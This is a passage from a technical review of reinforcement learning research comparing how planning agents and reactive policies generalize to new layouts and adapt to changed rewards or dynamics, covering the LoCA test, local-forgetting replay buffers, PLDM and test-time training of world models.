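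Zhao also identifies a failure that a purely reactive policy can't have. A generative model sometimes proposes a state that the agent can't reach, such as a room with no entrance. Most of the planning agents that Zhao examined pursued these targets anyway, which Zhao calls delusional planning. The problem may well be worse in a new environment, since the generator learned what is possible from other environments. Zhao addresses it by training a separate network to estimate whether a proposed target is feasible and reject it if not. This significantly improved several kinds of planning agent, including some that plan in the background.

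### When changes in training close the gap

Work in a neighbouring field gives reason for caution when comparing types of agent. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026; OOD means out-of-distribution) re-examines three of the benchmarks behind the frequent claim that policies written as short computer programs generalize better than neural networks. After a few changes to their training, the neural policies matched or exceeded the programs. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) give detailed figures for the same benchmarks in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*.

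One of them is TORCS, a car-racing simulator. In the original experiments, the neural policies drove faster than the programs on the training track but crashed on every new one. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that speed was the problem, so they halved the weight on forward speed in the reward, which made the cars more cautious. The neural policies were still harder to train than the programs, and 13 of 30 learned to complete the easier training track. About three quarters of those 13 completed one unseen track, and about two thirds completed another. On a harder training track, only 4 of 15 policies learned to finish a lap, but all four also finished both unseen tracks.

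Karel is a set of grid-world tasks in which agents train on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 cells and are tested on 100×100 grids. A neural policy that saw the entire grid solved the small versions of two tasks perfectly but scored zero on the large ones. The programs it was compared with received information only about the cells around them. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view, along with its own last action, it scored perfectly on both sizes in four of the five tasks. An agent with a local view can learn a rule such as following the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size.

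The results were less clear on the third benchmark, where a car has to leave a tight parking space. In Rajabpour and colleagues' tests, neural policies succeeded from 86% of starting positions at the training distances, but only 18% when the space was tighter. The programs succeeded from 26% and 16%. The programs had a smaller generalization gap, but the neural policies still did slightly better in the new situation. The 2026 paper lists this benchmark among those where modified neural policies can match or exceed the programs.

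Rajabpour and colleagues also looked for a task where programs should have an advantage, and chose search in a large maze with few walls. Following a wall doesn't work there, and the agent has to remember where it has been. They used a language model to write and improve candidate programs, and it arrived at breadth-first search. That program found the goal in every test, on both 20×20 and 100×100 mazes, while a neural policy with memory succeeded about 10% of the time on both sizes. Planning with the correct rules carried over perfectly to larger mazes, but the comparison is not matched, because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells to explore them. The result also comes from a single run.

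*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* argues that a type of policy can generalize only if it can represent a solution that works in the new situation and the training method can find that solution. The same distinction applies to planning. If a reactive policy fails on new levels because no network of its size could represent the right behaviour, search has an advantage that better training won't remove. If training failed to find the right behaviour, a different reward, a narrower view or more levels might close the gap. MuZero's score rose from 0.07 to 0.68 as it trained on more levels, which suggests that the training data explain much of the failure on Procgen.

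### Two reactive policies that generalize differently

Reactive policies can also differ from each other as much as they differ from planners. In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) compared two ways of training a policy to navigate simulated buildings. The agent sees through a camera and knows the direction and distance of its goal. One policy learned by trial and error with PPO. The other learned by behaviour cloning, copying demonstrations of the shortest paths computed by a planner. Both policies had the same architecture and trained in four buildings, with 2,000 pairs of starting point and goal in each.

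On pairs from the training set, the cloned policy succeeded about 96% of the time and took shorter routes than the PPO policy. PPO did better on new pairs in the same buildings, where it reached the goal in 96.75% of attempts, and in 14 buildings that neither policy had seen. When Song doubled the number of demonstrations, the cloned policy nearly caught up on a measure that rewards short paths, but it still reached the goal significantly less often.

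According to Song, PPO learns to combine pieces of earlier attempts, including failed ones, into new routes, whereas a cloned policy reproduces the general pattern of its demonstrations. A simpler possible explanation is that the cloned policy never learned what to do after a wrong turn because its demonstrations contained no mistakes, while PPO made many wrong turns in training and learned to recover from them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the two policies differed in both learning method and data.

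The comparison between MuZero and its twin has the same problem, since each agent gathered its own experience. If search led MuZero into more varied parts of its 500 levels, the twin might have done as well on new levels had it learned from the same data. Training the twin on MuZero's experience could test this.

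## Adapting when the rewards or the environment change

MuZero's zero-shot test on Meta-World required the agent both to discover a new reward and to plan for it. Experimenters can separate these two problems by letting an agent learn after a change and controlling what it sees. The idea for these tests comes from experiments on rats.

### Habits and plans in rats

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a complicated maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, and its errors fell steadily. Another group found nothing for ten days and improved only a little. When food appeared on the eleventh day, these rats needed one more day to do about as well as the rats that had always found food. They must have learned the layout without any reward, which psychologists call latent learning. A purely model-free learner would have needed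 many runs to update the value of each junction, working back from the food.

Reward devaluation tests the same ability by making a reward less desirable. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then fed the rats pellets away from the lever and gave them a drug that made them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, they pressed it less than before. Pressing had never made them ill, so they must have combined two facts, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant. In later experiments, rats with much longer training kept pressing, which suggests that the action had become a habit.

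### Exploring before any reward appears

In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023), Walker, Vértes and colleagues ran what amounts to a latent-learning experiment on machines. Their agents explored an environment that gave no rewards of its own, then learned tasks in the same environment or a similar one. During exploration, the agents earned a curiosity reward. A fixed network with random weights turned each observation into a vector, the agent trained another network to predict that vector, and the prediction error served as the reward. The error is large for observations unlike those the agent has already seen, so an agent that maximizes it seeks out unfamiliar places.

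The experiment used a MuZero agent with the self-predictive loss and the same kind of Q-learning twin as in the Procgen comparison. Either agent could explore, and either could then take over the trained network to learn the tasks, giving four pairings. A MuZero agent that takes over from the twin inherits the image encoder and the output layers attached to it, but must learn the dynamics from scratch. A twin that takes over from MuZero can't use the dynamics model, so it inherits only the other parts.

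In Crafter, every episode takes place in a new world from the same generator. The agents explored for 150 million steps, then had 1 million steps to learn from rewards for 22 achievements, such as gathering resources and making tools. If sᵢ is the percentage of fine-tuning episodes in which the agent reached achievement i, the Crafter score is

$$S=\exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

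This score favours breadth. If there were only two achievements, success rates of 50% and 50% would give a score of 50, while 99% and 1% would give about 13.

| Explored as | Learned the tasks as | Score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | MuZero | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| MuZero | Twin | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Twin | MuZero | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Twin | Twin | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| No exploration | MuZero | 4.4 | 8.5 |

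The agent that used MuZero throughout did best on both measures. Learning the tasks with MuZero instead of the twin raised the final reward by 7.7 if MuZero had also done the exploring, but by only 2.4 if the twin had. MuZero's advantage in learning the tasks therefore depended heavily on what it received from the exploration phase. MuZero also explored better than the twin, reaching more achievements before any task reward appeared, so the agent that took over from it had wider experience to start from, as well as a model.

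The other pairings rank differently depending on the measure. The agent that explored as MuZero and learned as a twin had the second-highest score but the lowest final reward. This may be because the score counts every fine-tuning episode, including early ones in which the agent is still exploring widely. The best agent's score also exceeded DreamerV3's 14.5, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and DreamerV3 had only the 1 million steps with rewards.

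Walker and colleagues reset some of the agent's inherited parts before fine-tuning to find out which ones mattered. Resetting the output layers of the dynamics model lowered performance slightly, and resetting the model itself lowered it further. Resetting the policy prior as well lowered it again, but the inherited reward and value estimates made no visible difference, probably because they had been trained to predict curiosity rewards. The agent benefited from both its inherited model of the world and its inherited tendency to explore, which determined the actions its search tried first.

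In RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm works at a desk with the same objects throughout, so only the rewards are new. MuZero learned nine tasks faster if it had explored first, but its final success rate was no higher. The speedup was clearest on harder tasks, such as lifting a block, and smaller on easy ones, such as opening a drawer. The comparison covered only three agents, and all of them used MuZero to learn the tasks, so it shows the value of exploring with MuZero but not the value of planning afterwards.

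In Meta-World, the agents explored with the objects from ten tasks and then learned five tasks with unseen objects. The agent that used MuZero throughout again did better than the other pre-trained agents, but its lead over a MuZero agent with no pre-training was small and lasted only about 20 million frames. The pairings that involved the twin did worse than MuZero with no pre-training.

Walker and colleagues suspect that the new objects caused the difference. The pre-trained model can still predict how the arm moves, but success usually depends on how an object responds, and the agent has no experience with that object. When a task depends mostly on the object, the pre-trained agent has nearly as much to learn as a new one. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The agents had about 85 million frames to learn the Meta-World tasks, so the agent with no pre-training also had much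 more time to catch up than in Crafter.

All of these agents could also gather rewards throughout the new task. Their scores measure how fast they learned, not whether they would work out the distant consequences of a single new fact, as the rats did with the pellets.

### Changing one reward

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a test for that ability. The Local Change Adaptation test, or LoCA, takes place in an environment with two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. An agent that enters the zone around T1 can't leave it until the episode ends.

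| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Only in the zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Anywhere |

In phase 2, the agent can discover that T1 now gives a reward of 1, but it observes nothing outside the zone. It also receives no signal that the task has changed.

In the gridworld that van Seijen and colleagues used, changing one reward switches the best destination for nearly every cell outside the zone. The discount factor is 0.97, and 0.97²³ is just under one half, so in phase 1 the agent should go to T1 unless T2 is at least 23 steps closer. After the change, it should go to T2 unless T1 is at least 23 steps closer. The grid is only 25 cells long, so few cells outside the zone meet either exception.

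An ideal planner lowers its predicted reward for T1 to 1 and keeps everything else it learned in phase 1. Placed in the middle of the grid, it compares a reward of 1 with a reward of 2 and heads for T2. A model-free agent updates its value estimates only from transitions it experiences, which in phase 2 all lie inside the zone. If it stores values in a table, the entries for the middle still reflect a reward of 4, so it heads for T1. If it uses a neural network, its values outside the zone may change too, but nothing in the training makes those changes correct.

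The original version of the test measures how much training the agent needs in phase 3 before it goes to T2 from the middle:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{i}(1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here fᵢ is the fraction of episodes in the i-th evaluation that end at T2, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Regret is 0 for an agent that succeeds from the start of phase 3, and 5,000 for one that fails completely for 5,000 steps and then always succeeds.

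In the gridworld, a planner that recomputed all its values from a learned model had a regret of 0. Its regret stayed at 0 when the experimenters made its model learn ten times more slowly, or when they added an irrelevant random variable that multiplied the number of states by five. Without the first two phases, slower learning had raised its regret from 7,290 steps to 78,790, and the extra states had raised it to 32,980, so performance on the test doesn't depend only on learning speed. Sarsa, a model-free method that learns the values of the actions it takes, had a regret of 14,920, and Q-learning had 39,520.

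To test MuZero, van Seijen and colleagues added a second end point to Mountain Car, at the bottom of the valley. MuZero adapted faster than the model-free agent, Sarsa. Its regret ranged from 2,240 to 6,120, depending on its settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. But MuZero didn't behave like an ideal planner, and doubling its search budget from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference.

### Why the planners failed

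The distance to the end points partly explains why a larger simulation budget didn't help. Each simulation adds one node to the search tree, so a search with 50 simulations can reach at most 50 steps ahead, but solving this task took 80 to 120 steps. From the middle, 50 simulations couldn't reach the changed reward, and 100 could reach it only if almost all of them followed a single path. MuZero's decisions therefore depended on its value function.

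*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) explains why that value function stayed out of date. When MuZero visits a state, it stores the value its search computed there and later uses that value as a training target. In phase 2 it visits only the zone around T1, so the stored targets for all other states still reflect the old reward, and MuZero keeps training its value function on them.

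Wan and colleagues also objected to the regret measure. In phase 3 the agent sees the entire environment, which lets almost any reinforcement learning method relearn a task. MuZero's lead over Sarsa may therefore reflect faster learning in general. Their version of the test evaluates the agent in phase 2, while it still trains only in the zone. An agent passes if it achieves close to the best possible return from starting points across the environment. It must also have mastered phase 1, since otherwise a failure in phase 2 would not be evidence about adaptation.

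Small differences between planners can determine whether they adapt. Wan and colleagues compared three simple planners that learned equally well in phase 1 of the gridworld. The first passed, using a one-step model to update the value of a randomly chosen state at every step. The second updated only its current state, and failed because that state was always inside the zone in phase 2. The third chose states at random but used a two-step model, which predicts the result of a given action followed by an action the agent would usually take. It also failed, because the agent's usual actions had led to T1 in phase 1 and the model's predictions therefore included the old policy.

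Sarsa earned more in phase 2 than either of the planners that failed, because it still walked to T1 and collected the reward of 1. Those planners mostly moved back and forth, as the shallow planners did in the corridor, and usually collected nothing.

PlaNet avoids both problems. It uses model-predictive control with a model learned from images and no value function. It samples action sequences in rounds, centring each round on the best sequences from the one before. Wan and colleagues gave it 25 rounds of 4,000 sequences, each 50 actions long. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which chooses actions with a trained actor and no search, on a simulated two-jointed arm with targets in opposite corners as T1 and T2. Both agents mastered phase 1 and failed phase 2.

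The failure came from the models, which both agents train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer keeps everything, it holds old samples in which the reward at T1 is 4 and new ones in which it is 1. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average reward, which is 2.5 if the two are equally common. T1 will still look better than T2 until old samples make up less than a third of those from T1. Wan and colleagues found that the models did overestimate the reward at T1. DreamerV2 kept going to the worse target even after much longer training in phase 3.

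In other runs, the researchers emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. DreamerV2 then predicted the right reward for T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a neural network on new data overwrites what it learned from old data. Training from a large buffer therefore leaves the model with outdated rewards, but using a small one makes it forget rewards that are still correct.

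An agent with a simpler model avoided this dilemma. Dyna is a background planning method that trains its value function on simulated steps. Wan and colleagues modified a linear version of Dyna, which describes each state by a few active features out of many, so learning about one state barely affects distant ones. This agent passed the test on Mountain Car, even when a random action replaced the chosen one half the time. A version with neural networks failed at every buffer size they tried.

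### Forgetting only what has changed

One repair is to delete old data only where new data arrives, as Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) did in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. Normally a new sample replaces the oldest one in the entire buffer. With local forgetting, it replaces the oldest one in its own neighbourhood, once that neighbourhood is full. In phase 2, new samples near T1 replace the ones with the old reward, while samples from T2 and the space in between remain.

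The agent has to learn which states are neighbours. It gathers experience by acting at random, then trains a network f that turns each state into a vector, with the loss

$$\lVert f(s)-f(s')\rVert^2+\Big(\beta-\sum_{\bar s}\lVert f(s)-f(\bar s)\rVert^2\Big)^2$$

Here s′ is one action away from s, and the states s̄ are randomly chosen other states. The first term pulls adjacent states together, and the second pushes the random states away until their squared distances add up to about β. Two states count as neighbours if the distance between their vectors is below a fixed threshold.

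With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna came close to the best possible return in phase 2. On Mountain Car, the buffer stored only about 30,000 samples, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. On a small grid world that the agent saw as images, it needed about 25,600 samples. Two ordinary buffers with 900,000 and 1.8 million samples also came close to the best return there for a while, but performance fell again as samples from the zone came to dominate them.

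PlaNet and DreamerV2 also passed the robot-arm test with local forgetting. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1, whereas it predicted about 2.5 with a large ordinary buffer. It also passed a version in which the targets moved between episodes. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that they tested only changes of reward, in environments that are easy to explore. The arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, so these results don't show that the method would work for agents like PlaNet in a task as long as Mountain Car.

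In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model itself. The agent groups states by their rewards, which in these tests always produced three regions: T1, T2 and everywhere else. Each region has its own data and model. When the agent receives a reward unlike any it has seen, it discards the data for the region where it received the reward and retrains only that region's model.

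Keeping three models took three times as much memory and time as keeping one. A version that shares one network but has a separate reward output for each region used about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. Both versions passed the test and adapted much faster than agents with local forgetting. The shared-network version also worked in PlaNet and Dreamer.

Partial models fit the LoCA test very closely, so their results may overstate how well they adapt. If a new reward appeared somewhere that had never given one, the agent would probably assign it to "everywhere else" and discard most of its data. Alver and colleagues also tried noisy rewards and a zone around T1 that became slippery, and partial models did well in both. But a slippery zone around T1 gives an agent outside it no reason to prefer T1. The version that needs less compute retrains only a reward output after the change,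 so it can pass without learning that the floor is slippery.

### Having a planner and adapting like one

LoCA results don't divide planning agents according to when they plan.

| Agent | Searches when acting | With an ordinary large buffer | With local forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| DreamerV2 | No | Fails | Passes |
| Dyna with neural networks | No | Fails | Passes |

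To pass, an agent needs a model that is right about both the changed reward and the unchanged parts of the environment, and it must use that model to revise its decisions in places it hasn't visited since the change. PlaNet revises its decisions by searching when it acts. DreamerV2 and Dyna revise theirs by training on simulated experience that starts from states across the environment, although their new real experience comes only from the zone.

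MuZero has a planner but cannot reliably carry out the second step. Local forgetting alone would probably not fix this, because the buffer would still hold outdated value targets for states outside the zone. Searching again from those states might gradually spread the effect of the new reward outwards, but none of these studies tested this.

The outcome also depends on which parts of an agent continue to learn. If all training stopped after phase 1, even PlaNet would fail, because its model would still predict a reward of 4 at T1. If only the model continued to learn, PlaNet could pass but DreamerV2 could not, because its actor would still choose actions that lead to T1. A planning agent given the new reward function directly, like the one in the corridor, has an easier problem than PlaNet or DreamerV2.

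### Changes in the dynamics

LoCA changes a reward in one place, but a worn motor or a heavier load changes the effects of the agent's actions everywhere. Local forgetting is less suitable for such a change, because old data from places the agent hasn't revisited are wrong too. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) examines when an agent should discard all its older data.

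They start with a simple estimation problem. Suppose an agent estimates one number in its model, such as the strength of a motor, from nₒ old observations and n_f new ones. Each has noise variance σ², and the old observations are off by an amount M because the motor has since weakened. The best weight on the old data is

$$\beta^{*}=\frac{\sigma^2/n_f}{M^2+\sigma^2/n_o+\sigma^2/n_f}$$

If σ = 1 and there are 10,000 old observations and 100 new ones, the old data should get 99% of the weight when nothing has changed, 50% when M is 0.1, and 1% when M is 1. A large set of old data can therefore be worth keeping even if it is slightly wrong.

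Yang and colleagues then tested DreamerV3 on a simulated walking robot. One version of the agent trained on its full history and the other only on its latest 10,000 transitions. The table gives the average return over the 90,000 frames after the change, during which the agents kept learning.

| Change | Full history | Latest 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
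| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Motors alternating between full and half strength | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Discarding old data helped after a large permanent change, but hurt when the old dynamics returned or never went away. In separate runs, keeping only recent data raised the return by 68 when the motors dropped to 50% strength, but lowered it by 154 after a smaller drop, to 60%. After a permanent change, using a random sample of 10,000 transitions from the full history did worse than using the full history, so the benefit came from using recent data, not less data.

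After losing a motor, TD-MPC2, which plans when it acts, kept a return of nearly 800 with all its old data retained, compared with 232 for DreamerV3. Discarding the old data raised TD-MPC2's return by only 8, well within the margin of error. This is consistent with planning when acting making an agent more robust to damage, but the two agents also differ in their models, networks and training. Running TD-MPC2 from its policy network alone would help separate these explanations.

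Outside a simulation, the agent must also notice the change. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 agent that monitors its own prediction error and drops old data when it detects a shift. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) studies an easier case, in which the learner knows when a change may occur and the most of the model it can affect, but not which rewards or transitions have changed.

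A method can detect a change and still choose the wrong response to it. Yang and colleagues wrote a rule that estimates the size of a change from how the robot's joints respond to its actions, and applied it to completed runs. The rule detected the drop to half strength one episode later in all five runs, but chose the better buffer in only three. Across 24 runs with different kinds of change, it chose correctly in 19.

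## Planning from recorded data in new layouts

MuZero and its model-free counterpart each gathered their own experience, so part of MuZero's lead may come from better data. Training every agent on the same recorded data removes this difference. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares one planner with five methods that learn reactive policies this way, using 23 datasets from simple navigation tasks. The planner did best in mazes that none of the agents had seen, but one of the policies did far better than the planner when the data lacked a crucial step.

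The datasets contain observations and actions but no rewards. At test time, the agent receives an observation of the state it should reach. This gives the planner its goal, which MuZero had to learn on the new Meta-World tasks.

### How PLDM plans

The planner is called PLDM, short for Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model, and Sobal and colleagues introduced it in the same work. An encoder h turns an observation into a vector, called a latent state. A predictor f takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. Training encodes the first observation of a recorded stretch, applies the predictor along the recorded actions, and compares each prediction with the encoding of what really followed:

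$$\hat z_0=h(s_0),\qquad \hat z_t=f(\hat z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad \text{loss}=\sum_{t}\lVert \hat z_t-h(s_t)\rVert^2$$

An encoder that gave every observation the same vector would bring this loss to zero but be useless. Additional loss terms prevent this by keeping the vectors varied and training a small network to recover each action from the latent states before and after it.

To act, PLDM looks for the sequence of H actions with the lowest summed distance to the goal:

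$$\text{cost}(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\lVert h(s_{\text{goal}})-f(\hat z_t,a_t)\rVert$$

It uses a form of model-predictive control that samples many noisy versions of a plan and averages them, giving low-cost versions more weight. It replans after every step in most of the experiments and after every fourth step in the varied mazes. It has no policy prior and no value function trained on rewards.

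Summing the cost over every step affects how far ahead the planner must look. Suppose the goal is just behind a wall, at a distance of 2, and the way around takes the agent through distances of 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The detour costs 27, while waiting at the wall costs 2 per step. A planner that looks 13 steps ahead waits, at a cost of 26, and one that looks 14 steps ahead takes the detour. If the cost counted only the distance at the end of the plan, looking 8 steps ahead would be enough.

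The five other methods train a policy that runs no search:

- GCBC copies the recorded actions that led towards a given goal.
- GCIQL learns the value of each state for each goal and trains a policy to favour actions that lead to high values.
- HIQL trains one policy to choose intermediate goals and another to reach them.
- CRL learns to judge which goals are reachable from which states, and trains a policy on these judgements.
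- HILP learns a space in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them. Its policy can move in any direction in this space, and at test time the agent asks it to move towards the goal.

### Good data and data with gaps

The first environment has two rooms joined by a door. The agent is a dot in a 64×64 image and has 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a goal in the other room. The walls and the door never move, so the environment itself is familiar. Sobal and colleagues trained each method on 3 million steps of good data, and then on the same amount of data in which no trajectory passed through the door. The table gives the average success rate over three training runs.

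| Method | Good data | No trajectories through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

PLDM's score of 79.6% on good data is the lowest of the six methods, although another version of the paper gives 97.8%, second only to HILP. Either way, planning had no advantage over the best policy in a familiar environment with plenty of good data. The same was true in a test on a single fixed maze, where every method succeeded at least 97% of the time.

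Without trajectories through the door, PLDM still did better than four of the policies, though its lead over HIQL was small compared with the variation between HIQL's runs. HILP succeeded every time. Sobal and colleagues suggest that the structure of HILP's space lets it connect trajectories from the two rooms. PLDM's model had no recorded example of a step through the door. If it predicted that the door was closed, that would have had the same effect as the false wall in the corridor.

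PLDM did better when the data contained every kind of step but no complete routes. The longest route in the two rooms takes about 90 steps. When Sobal and colleagues cut the recorded episodes to as few as 16 steps, the four methods other than HILP and PLDM failed. Those four take most of their training goals from the same episode as the starting state, so they get little training on distant goals, even when the data covers every step along the way. A planner can learn its model from short episodes and join the pieces at test time, and HILP can keep following a direction. HILP and PLDM were also the most robust when random movements replaced good trajectories. PLDM needed the least data, succeeding almost 50% of the time after training on a few thousand steps.

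The results were similar for a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. HILP and PLDM succeeded in all their trials, even when trained on short trajectories, where the other methods failed, though each method had only ten trials. The conference version of *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* says PLDM combines trajectories about as well as leading model-free methods. An agent can thus combine old experience in new ways without searching when it acts, if its training gives the policy a suitable structure.

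### Mazes that no agent had seen

The second environment tests procedural generalization. Each maze is a 4×4 grid in which between half and three quarters of the cells are open. The agent is a point mass that can accelerate in any direction, and it observes its own velocity and an image of the maze from above. The training data are always 1 million steps of random actions, split across 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes. The tests use 40 new mazes, with the goal at least three cells from the start.

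PLDM generalized best and could solve new mazes after training on only five, whereas the policies failed. Sobal and colleagues also sorted test mazes by edit distance, the number of cells in which a maze differs from the most similar training maze. As this distance increased, every policy's success rate fell, but PLDM's held up. These rates are coarse because each distance has only five mazes with five trials each, so a single trial changes the rate by 4 percentage points.

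An analysis of HILP indicates that it failed because the distances in its learned space were accurate in the training mazes but wrong in new ones. PLDM's predictor needs only a local rule for how pushes and walls affect movement, which should carry over to a new maze more easily than distances along entire routes. The random data covered this rule well because episodes began all over the maze. Unlike MuZero, PLDM also has no policy prior that would steer its search towards the old routes.

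The comparison doesn't show that planning alone made the difference, because it wasn't matched like the one between MuZero and its twin. The policies used published implementations, whose networks differed from PLDM's. PLDM's network for these mazes was convolutional throughout, so it applied the same small calculation at every position in the image. Such a network is well suited to learning a local rule about walls. A policy with a similar network might have generalized better, just as a local view let reactive policies handle much larger grids in Karel.

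There were also only forty mazes, and the policies might have improved with hundreds, as MuZero did on Procgen. The experiment shows that a planner can generalize from very few layouts when its model learns the right local rule, which matters if layouts are hard to record.

Sobal and colleagues proposed PLDM and designed both environments, though they adjusted the other methods' settings for each maze dataset. All the tasks involved navigating a fully visible environment with deterministic dynamics. PLDM was about 100 times slower than the policies, taking 13.4 seconds for a 200-step episode that GCIQL completed in 0.12 seconds. In an earlier version of the work, Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy to imitate the planner where speed matters. Testing such a policy in new mazes would show how much of PLDM's success requires search at decision time.

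### From reaching a goal to avoiding it

Another test changed the task but not the environment. In the two rooms, a chaser followed the shortest path to the agent, which had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. Sobal and colleagues tested the PLDM and HILP agents they had already trained on good data, without training them further. They gave each agent the chaser's position as its goal and reversed the objective. PLDM searched for plans that maximized the distance to the chaser, and HILP's policy moved in the direction opposite to the one that led to the chaser. The other four methods could not be tested this way because their policies accept only goals to reach.

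PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance from the chaser, possibly because moving directly away from a chaser can lead into a corner, whereas a planner can compare several ways out. The result agrees with the corridor example, but it covers only one new task, and reversing the sign of an old objective is a simple change. The test also doesn't cover tasks that depend on information missing from the latent state.

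### How a frozen model goes wrong

A planner's model may be less accurate in a new layout even if the planner still outperforms a policy. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models*, using models of the same general type as PLDM's. One model was trained on 25 maze layouts and tested on five new ones. Another was trained in a single medium-sized maze and tested with its usual dynamics, with a lighter agent, and with stronger damping. The planner either improved a plan by following the gradient of its cost or sampled plans in rounds, as PlaNet does.

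The researchers then let the models keep learning from the results of their actions. AdaJEPA, an earlier method, updates the model after each short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and restores the original weights at the end of every episode. JEPA-TTT keeps its updates between episodes, and the table shows a version that updates after every chunk. The researchers' own method, sft-JEPA, combines fast updates, discarded after each episode, with slow ones it keeps.

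| Model | Medium maze, gradient planner | New layouts, gradient planner | New layouts, sampling planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 81.3% | 60.7% | 54.0% |
| AdaJEPA | 83.6% | 65.3% | 56.7% |
| JEPA-TTT, frequent updates | 81.6% | 80.7% | 74.2% |
| sft-JEPA | 84.9% | 77.3% | 74.7% |

The 81.3% and 60.7% results come from two models trained on different data, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the harm from new layouts. A test in which the agent pushes objects into place gives a cleaner measure because it uses a single frozen model. With the gradient planner, that model succeeded in 46.8% of attempts with the four shapes from its training and in 30.2% with three new shapes.

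Continued learning recovered much of the performance lost in new layouts, mostly through methods that retain information from earlier episodes. The frozen model's zero-shot score was 60.7%. The methods that retain information ran for 150 episodes and saw each of the five layouts about 30 times, so their larger gains reflect adaptation through practice in those layouts. AdaJEPA, which starts afresh each episode, gained less than 5 percentage points.

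Niu and colleagues also examined what kind of error misleads the planner. While the agent pushed objects, they repeatedly stopped the simulator, tried nine different action chunks from the same state, and compared the predicted results with the real ones. They divided the error into an offset b, which is the same for every action, and a remainder d(a) that depends on the action a. If z(a) is the true result and g the goal, the planner measures the distance

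$$\lVert z(a)+b+d(a)-g\rVert=\lVert z(a)+d(a)-(g-b)\rVert$$

The equation shows that an offset has the same effect as moving the goal, even though it leaves the differences between actions unchanged. For example, if positions lie on a line and the goal is at 10, a model whose predictions are all too high by 2 makes the planner stop at 8. The model places the agent at 10 when it is actually at 8.

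The offset made up between 43% and 79% of the frozen model's squared error, depending on the shape. AdaJEPA mainly corrected this offset. In a version of AdaJEPA that updates only the predictor, adding the shared part of its correction to the frozen model recovered 91% of the gain in success. The necessary correction varied between episodes. Reusing the correction from the end of the previous episode reduced success with a new shape to 16.0%, compared with 24.7% for the frozen model and 40.7% with a correction fitted during the episode.

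Errors that depend on the action took longer to correct, because the agent sees the result of only one chunk in each state it visits. Learning had hardly reduced these errors after 10 episodes with a new shape, but they were 18% smaller after 100. Niu and colleagues believe that such errors matter more in new layouts and with new objects, which would explain why the agents benefited from remembering earlier episodes there. A planner that enters an unfamiliar maze only once would get little of this benefit.

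### Robot arms in unfamiliar conditions

Niu and colleagues ran a harder test of transfer in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. The world model had learned from recordings of real robots and planned in the kitchens without training there. With the model frozen, the planner succeeded in 8.3% of attempts to reach a position and 25.0% of attempts to place an object. With sft-JEPA, the rates rose to 44.8% and 38.5% over 32 episodes of each task. A planner with a broadly trained model can still fail most of the time in an unfamiliar setting. The experiment didn't include a reactive policy trained on the same recordings, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better.

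In another test, the researchers altered the controls of a simulated robot arm run by LeWAM, a system that combines a policy that generates actions with a model that predicts their results. They used the updated model to find commands that would produce the movements the policy intended. Rotating the arm's horizontal commands by 60 degrees reduced success on a puzzle task from 79.3% to 8.7% with a frozen model and to 50.0% with sft-JEPA. On a scene-arranging task, success fell from 96.7% to 22.0% with a frozen model and to 76.0% with sft-JEPA.

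The policy in this system still chooses the movement, and the model only translates it into commands. A model that keeps learning can thus help a largely reactive agent after the dynamics change. When the rotation varied between episodes and the arm was also worn, sft-JEPA's success on the puzzle was only 30.7%, because the agent could carry over less from earlier episodes.

### Choosing between imagined futures

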